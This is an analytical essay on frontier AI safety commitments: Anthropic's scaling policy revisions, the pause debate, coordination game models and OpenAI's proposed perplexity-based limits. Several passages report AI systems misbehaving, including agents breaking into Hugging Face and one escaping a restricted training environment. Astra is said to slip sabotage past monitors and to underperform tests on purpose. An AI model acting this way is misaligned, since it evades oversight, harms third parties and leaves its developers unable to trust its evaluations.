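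The two also disagreed about what such a document was for. Habryka saw a conflict between forecasting what a company expects to do and making a promise that binds it. He thought that if companies can't take back what they publish, they will avoid writing anything that might hurt them, and their leaders' real views will stay hidden. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good for a policy to be hard to weaken. He also thought a written policy would help employees object or blow the whistle when the company departed from it.

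Habryka later gave an example of false comfort. People told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so it must be possible. He thinks they would have chosen different strategies if they had known how unlikely it was. A participant who had discussed high-security AI with funders and policy groups said that nobody in those discussions had mentioned Anthropic's policy. Habryka answered that he meant people without a security background. Both accounts are only recollections of conversations, but Karnofsky has since agreed that the goal of preventing such theft could not be met on the expected timetable.

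Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that Anthropic had benefited from people believing its promises were firm, and that weakening those promises made future cooperation harder. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in such complaints, but was surprised how few critics could say who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it.

### What engagement cost the field

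In 2023 Habryka was already worried that AI companies were hiring the people who might criticise them. He believed most people working on AI safety were employed by companies trying to build extremely capable AI. He feared that if he waited to object until a policy had clearly failed, too many careers and reputations might depend on good relations with those companies for an objection to matter. Greenblatt shared the concern. He wanted employees to write down in advance what would make them resign publicly, so that they would not get used to each small disappointment. *What just happened?* makes the related argument that fear of criticising powerful people and a habit of assuming good faith kept the alignment community from openly acknowledging who was reasoning dishonestly.

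After Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, Habryka made a broader criticism in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that around 2023 the AI safety community had to choose between two political strategies. One was to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for measures to slow it immediately, such as limits on computing power. The other was to ask for rules that would take effect only if tests found danger. He estimated that around 60% of talent and funding went to the second strategy, through testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research and through policy work inside companies and governments, and he called the whole effort "a huge waste of resources".

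Several people disputed the figure. One noted that many researchers had kept working on ways to understand or reduce misalignment. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations began before if-then commitments, and that evaluations had always received more resources because they are useful for other reasons. He added that most people in AI safety worked on neither.

Habryka argued that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic, and that most of the company's safety work was organised around its scaling policy. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right", because a policy can provide a framework for work without being the reason for it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and guessed that the policy was responsible for 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic.

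This concession greatly affects the total. If Anthropic has half of the field's talent and the policy accounts for 15% to 20% of its work, that is only 8% to 10% of the field's work. To reach Habryka's 60%, everyone outside Anthropic would have to have been working on conditional rules, and nobody in the discussion had counted how many were. Habryka may have meant 60% of the people and money outside the companies, in which case the concession doesn't affect his figure, but the figure then describes a much smaller group.

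Beth Barnes of METR disputed his account of the organisation's purpose. She said its broad aim had always been to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe, by working out how dangerous current and near-future systems are and explaining the results without campaigning. She acknowledged that she may have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. METR's 2023 outline, one of the texts that launched the idea, suggests that she did.

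Barnes also denied that METR had taken many experienced researchers away from other work. She said only two or three of its employees had previously worked full time on technical AI safety. A reader answered with a list of 14 staff who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, and said she could name 30 people at Anthropic with years of technical safety experience, though she expected to be wrong about one or two. Habryka agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed more talent than METR, but he cared less about technical researchers because he thought organisers and communicators were scarcer and more valuable.

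The larger disagreement is about what those people could have achieved otherwise. Karnofsky said that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that this counted even more heavily against calls for an immediate pause than against conditional rules. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, and more interest in rules based on tests. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because researchers would have lost useful years of alignment work with almost no reduction in risk.

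Habryka answered that he had been arguing for measures that would slow development gradually, such as making developers liable for harm or halting data centre construction, rather than for a sudden pause in 2023. His best example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have introduced some liability and did not depend on evaluations. He thought it was the closest anyone had come to success, and that political support for slowing AI was about as strong as he had expected in 2023, or slightly stronger.

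Karnofsky found this comparison much harder to judge. He had always favoured raising awareness of the risks, and he thought testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed companies' behaviour in ways that made later laws possible. Another participant, who had campaigned for a conditional treaty, saw no interest in either approach and thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to lobbying and public awareness.

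One participant who had disagreed with Habryka wrote that Habryka's perspective on scaling policies had "aged better than mine", while still rejecting significant parts of his new argument. This is a fair judgment of the companies' promises, since Habryka doubted in 2023 that companies would commit to anything that really constrained them, but it doesn't settle whether direct campaigning would have worked. Weak political will may mean that such a campaign was hopeless, as Karnofsky believes, but we would also expect it if many people who could have built support spent those years on something else.

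## Whether companies stop when their rules say stop

A forecast is a company's estimate of what it will do, and a plan is what it currently intends to do. A company that departs from either may look unreliable, but it hasn't broken a promise. When a company makes a commitment, it invites others to rely on it and gives them grounds for complaint if it changes course. The commitment's strength depends on who can hold the company to it and who can change the terms.

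By this measure, scaling policies were always fairly weak commitments. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic described "a public commitment" to a framework that would evolve. Anthropic's board could approve a new version after consulting the company's trust, and outsiders could do little except criticise it.

Criticism can still affect whether a company keeps its promise to stop. Suppose a company would lose 40 units by stopping, values the reduction in risk at 20, and would lose 10 in trust by breaking its promise. It will carry on, because 20 and 10 add up to less than 40. If the loss of trust were 25, it would stop. A promise backed only by reputation can therefore change the decision of a company whose own concern is nearly strong enough to make it stop, but it won't restrain a company that cares little about the danger.

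### Why a promise to stop needs an exception

A company that stops alone may achieve little if a less careful rival soon builds the same model, and it may lose the income and influence it uses for safety work. METR's 2023 outline therefore allowed an exception but made it burdensome to use. A company could continue past its limits only if it thought the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It also had to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

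The company would have to tell its employees, its board and government officials that it was using the exception and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would also have to say that its own systems were among those posing an immediate risk of catastrophe. Few executives would want to say that just before a product launch, and officials would find it hard to do nothing.

Without that admission, the exception can make the rule ineffective. Leading AI companies often reach similar abilities within months of one another. If a company may continue whenever a less careful rival is close, the rule restrains it only when it has a long lead or all its rivals are careful too.

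Later versions of the exception were easier to invoke. In his Carnegie primer, Karnofsky suggested that a company might drop its commitments if an actor not following them was "close to building more capable models than ours", though he referred readers to METR's fuller wording. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but according to GovAI, the second version broadened it. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would still have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and make a case to the US government for regulation.

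In 2026 Karnofsky said he would soften METR's language about "unacceptably high" and "immediate" risk. He had expected evaluations to provide clearer evidence and policymakers to be more willing to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. A company could honestly make METR's declaration if it knew its model was dangerous, but not if it couldn't tell.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise that Anthropic would pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

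Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement: its test results remained ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

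Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

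| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
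| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the systems' abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers top states' hackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

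Anthropic expected to meet its industry recommendations in the first and third rows. In the last row, it expected to lead the industry but would not guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. The gap between the company's plan and what it thinks safety requires is therefore widest at the most dangerous level.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In its Risk Reports, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any decision to go ahead.

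The reports keep part of METR's admission, but Anthropic doesn't have to say that its scaling is no longer safe. It does promise to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it considers the risk across the industry high and justifies continuing by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the comparison plays a major role in the decision.

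Anthropic must get outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have no power to stop a release, though their comments can embarrass the company.

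### The remaining promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both for highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a rival has a better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

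Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against even one careless rival. They may not apply against a secretive rival either, since Anthropic would lack the evidence it requires. Karnofsky said companies find it very hard to know the state of each other's safeguards, and sometimes even of each other's models. He described the appendix as a signal of intentions and didn't claim it would solve the coordination problem.

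Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix did not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as the point at which a model could replace the scarce experts otherwise needed to develop them.

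Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and that version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Full Risk Reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report.

The most important later changes concern the threshold for AI research, because it controls both the promises to delay and the required outside review. In February, a model passed this threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, Anthropic's models had to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress had to double for reasons plausibly linked to automation and seem likely to speed up further as a result. If AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed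 it by as much, the threshold would not apply. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That is a fair reason to revise a definition, but the company had still changed the main condition for its remaining promises twice in less than five months.

The company did carry out some of what it promised in February. In August it published a Risk Report that included a long argument about misalignment and Claude's review of that argument. In October, almost three months early, it met its goal of matching outside bounty hunters at finding flaws in its filters, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

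### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him up so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. By Habryka's account, some also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

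In an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, someone complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He pointed to the passage in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures.

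Habryka thought that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. In his view, whether Anthropic paused would depend on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. He also thought the company had gained a great deal from the impression of a stronger commitment, which made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI and quieted some of its critics.

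Another critic accepted that a policy described as a living document would change, but had expected better tests and adjusted safeguards, not the removal of the whole if-then structure. The same critic said some people had chosen careers partly because of that structure. Others saw a pattern in which employees had first reassured them that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI abilities, and the scaling policy became the new reassurance when that stopped being true.

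Mowshowitz also objected to the substance. Under the second version's exception, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a careless rival had already created the danger, or soon would, and Anthropic would add little to it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old rule whatever the consequences. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a quiet one shortly before a release.

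Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, and he held the company responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He doubted that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a document, and thought it better to admit this.

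He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would look like a false alarm and help its rivals attract money and staff. He compared the situation to a contest in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He thought a pause might be right in other circumstances, but he had very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance, because they would depend so much on politics and on what evidence people would find convincing.

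Anthropic could have kept the old rule and used its exception when needed. Karnofsky said this would not obviously have been wrong. His main objection was that, until then, staff would remain under pressure to avoid findings that could force a pause. Version 3.0 reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and deciding that it is can lead to a delay or an outside review.

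Hubinger replied that he had said only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and had not promised they would never change. This is accurate, but people who ask when a company will stop usually want to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a clear condition if the company can remove it.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be and was trying to work out which firm commitments would now have the most effect. Habryka replied that nobody can learn this by experimenting with firm commitments, because a promise made as an experiment isn't firm.

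### GovAI's assessment

The analysts at GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 but then became more favourable. They considered three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

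They still expected the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely. A company that broke an explicit promise would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while one that published a report admitting high risk would probably face a weaker reaction. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would copy the looser promises without the new reports.

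GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what its rivals did. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These commitments would demand relatively little of Anthropic, and outsiders could check them more easily than whether a risk is acceptable. GovAI also noted that if competition is the real problem, then by its own argument Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

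### How other companies treat their rivals' conduct

OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect than the one Anthropic had before 2026. OpenAI can use it only after another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could use its exception as soon as another developer was about to pass a threshold.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later but attracted far more criticism, because people had understood its earlier policy as a promise to act alone.

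| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's outline (2023) | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably risky and other remedies have failed | Tell staff, the board and governments that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
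| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | At any time outside the cases in Appendix A, since the stricter measures are only recommendations | Publish its reasoning, including a comparison with rivals if it relies on one |

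### What companies did in 2026

On 7 April, six weeks after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from the public. It gave access only to selected partners, who used the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it offered the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

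No written threshold required the restriction, so the case supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But the restriction did not cover Anthropic's own staff, and the decision did not require the company to stop building more capable models.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and resumed the large training run for Astra on 28 August. The pause lasted about five and a half weeks if the run stopped on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack, or three weeks if it stopped on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability.

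The framework's Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to restrict work on Astra. But no threshold covered an attack by OpenAI's own agents, and the company used its own judgement to decide when training could resume.

Anthropic announced a longer delay in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

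The written policy may have had some influence on the delay. Eleven days before Amodei's announcement, the Swedish news summary *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. But Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a "higher standard of safety", not as something a threshold had required.

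The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's standing with investors, since its shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Six weeks is a real delay in an industry that releases models every few months, but it is not clearly the kind of sacrifice he had in mind.

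It is also much less than some critics want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international agreement. In a passage Lifland quoted, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is still a condition for stopping, but unlike the 2023 policy, it comes with no test for whether it has been met.

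## Limits agreed between companies

A company's halt does more good if its rivals halt under the same conditions. In the earlier worked example, stopping a dangerous model reduced the expected loss by 80 units, but by only 30 if a rival had an even chance of building an equally dangerous one. If the rival adopts the same rule and its chance of going ahead falls to 5%, the halt reduces the loss by 75. A company that halts also loses fewer customers and staff to competitors if they have stopped too.

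In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. Starting in July, employees and executives at the leading companies called for ways to slow down together.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each choose between caution and racing. The higher a company's number, the better the outcome is for that company.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
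| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer joint caution to a joint race, but being cautious alone is the worst outcome for either. Company A should therefore do whatever it expects company B to do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *q*, caution is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so A should be cautious only if *q* is above 50%. If A instead had four rivals that decided independently, and joint caution required all four to be cautious, each would have to be about 84% likely to be cautious.

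A conditional promise removes much of this fear. If A is cautious only as long as B is, and can quickly see what B is doing, A no longer risks ending up with 0. B then chooses between joint caution, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 1.

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the temptation to cheat is stronger. Raising the value of racing against a cautious rival from 2 to 4 represents this, and each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does. A conditional promise can still work if cheating is detected soon enough. If B races secretly for a fraction *s* of the period, until A notices and starts racing too, B gets 4*s* + (1 − *s*), which is more than 3 only if *s* is over two thirds. However, if a short head start is enough to win the race, even early detection may come too late.

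Karnofsky objected that a pause by Anthropic alone would help rivals attract money and staff. Some rivals would therefore welcome such a pause, and neither version of the table describes a company that also sees little danger in racing. Such a company might value racing alone at 4, a joint race at 2 and joint caution at 1. A's conditional promise lets it choose only between joint caution and a joint race, so it races. Only a law, outside pressure or new evidence about the danger would change its decision.

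### From a petition to a proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them.

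The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down could sign the same text. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies had to coordinate to slow the race.

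The statement is some evidence that people at several companies would prefer to be cautious together than to race each other. It is weak evidence of what the companies would do, because signing it did not require anyone to give anything up.

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that Amodei called in September for developers to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted common safety standards that would give developers shared triggers for caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

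OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they proposed two principles for limiting it. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

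Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's models may already be close to failing this test, depending on how strict it is, because Astra sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

Altman and Brockman argued that companies need shared rules so that careful developers do not fall behind. As an example, they said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment.

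In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair when applied to evolving limits alone, because a company could loosen such a limit whenever it became inconvenient. Requiring the company to demonstrate safeguards first could prevent this, but only if someone other than the company decides what counts as sufficient.

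### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a measure that companies can't interpret differently. Their existing thresholds depend on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

Suppose a model predicts three words of a new text, one at a time, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The model's perplexity is the inverse, 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

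Pachocki (2026) had made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that progress in prediction is central to progress in AI, because most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's results, although they would help competitors judge the company's position. He also suggested that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

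OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code and found about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of code rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and to about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68. Small changes in log-perplexity can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

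One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can measure it before post-training, much earlier than most tests of dangerous abilities. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it had remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would not account for. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a compute cap at that level would have allowed them.

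The recent trend shows why the choice of number would matter so much. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), estimated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A limit set 0.06 below the best existing model would take about two years and nine months to reach at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one. Some of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured it, a concern of the philosopher Toby Ord that Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of test data.

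People who think the risk is low have less reason to accept a perplexity limit than to accept the rules proposed in 2023, because the limit could stop a model even if nobody had found a dangerous ability in it.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own results and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

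His main objection was that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. It describes the network before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

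| Model | Log-perplexity, about | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, so a high loss is a poor reason to think a model is weak.

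Kaplan also thought the limit would be easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but it might be unclear whether other changes, such as training a model to predict several words at once, were cheating.

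Kaplan's third concern was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and had evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's account of the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This fits Anthropic's earlier simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which only a model trained to cheat carried out the attack. A perplexity limit would be much safer if combined with the safety documentation that OpenAI had proposed in September for frontier reinforcement learning runs.

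Kaplan preferred to track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wanted outside auditors, working inside the companies, to check the results. Amodei had proposed a further rule that companies wait a set number of days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for AI research.

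These measures would cover the gains that perplexity misses, but they share the weaknesses of ordinary tests. A model can underperform on a capability test on purpose, as Astra could when testers told it to. To disguise a model's loss, a company would have to tamper with the training or the measurement. Using both would make cheating harder. Kaplan and OpenAI already agree that a limit should depend partly on whether people can monitor a model.

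### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on pretraining loss could have little effect for long periods. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. It would have mattered much more in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

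Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect of a limit from models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best open models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a limit would also put more effort into post-training, which would make the slowdown smaller.

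Larsen and colleagues thought that post-training might already be able to turn an existing pretrained network into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably design smarter successors despite the limit. They also warned of an overhang, a stock of better training methods that companies discover but do not use while the limit lasts. AI abilities could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it, and anyone who stole the methods could use them before then. Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2023 against a ban that covered only large training runs.

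Even so, Larsen and colleagues supported the proposal. A temporary delay still provides time for safety work, and companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They would have liked the proposal much more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods. This second limit would reduce the overhang but be harder to check, because outsiders can count large training runs more easily than ideas.

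### What the companies have not settled

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Companies can't directly compare the losses they publish for their models, because each uses its own test data and units. Larsen and colleagues thought an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test. Choosing the limit would be harder. Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so a number chosen today would be partly a guess about what the next models can do.

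Checking that companies keep to the limit would require more access than outsiders normally get. A company could cross the limit with a model it never releases, and the lowest loss Anthropic published is for a system it uses only internally. Larsen and colleagues suggested that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train a model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. METR had far less access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

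Altman hoped that a discussion of perplexity would help companies carry out the promise they made under a White House accord to set common safety standards. But a promise between American companies would not bind Chinese developers. If the companies in an agreement slowed to half speed, a developer outside it that was six months behind and continued at full speed would catch up in a year. It might take longer if it had been relying on the leaders' discoveries, but the leaders would still have a reason to abandon the agreement before it caught up. Developers that publish their weights raise a further problem, since anyone with enough computing power can continue post-training a downloaded model.

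Competition law could also be an obstacle. Authorities in the United States and Europe are generally suspicious of agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce, and they could see a joint promise not to train better models as one, even if its purpose was safety. Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as a limit that each laboratory could adopt on its own, which would probably carry less legal risk than a contract. But it would give rivals less assurance, because each company could withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in February.

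## Government testing before release as a source of public evidence

A limit that several companies share needs someone outside those companies to take the measurements, and a government institute is an obvious candidate. Supporters of conditional rules also hoped that government tests would produce evidence strong enough to persuade people who did not trust the companies. The argument has five steps:

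1. A public body gets access to a new model before its release.
2. Its staff test the model competently in the time they have.
3. They learn something that the developer did not know or would not have published.
4. The finding reaches lawmakers or the public.
5. It persuades them to adopt a rule or enforce one.

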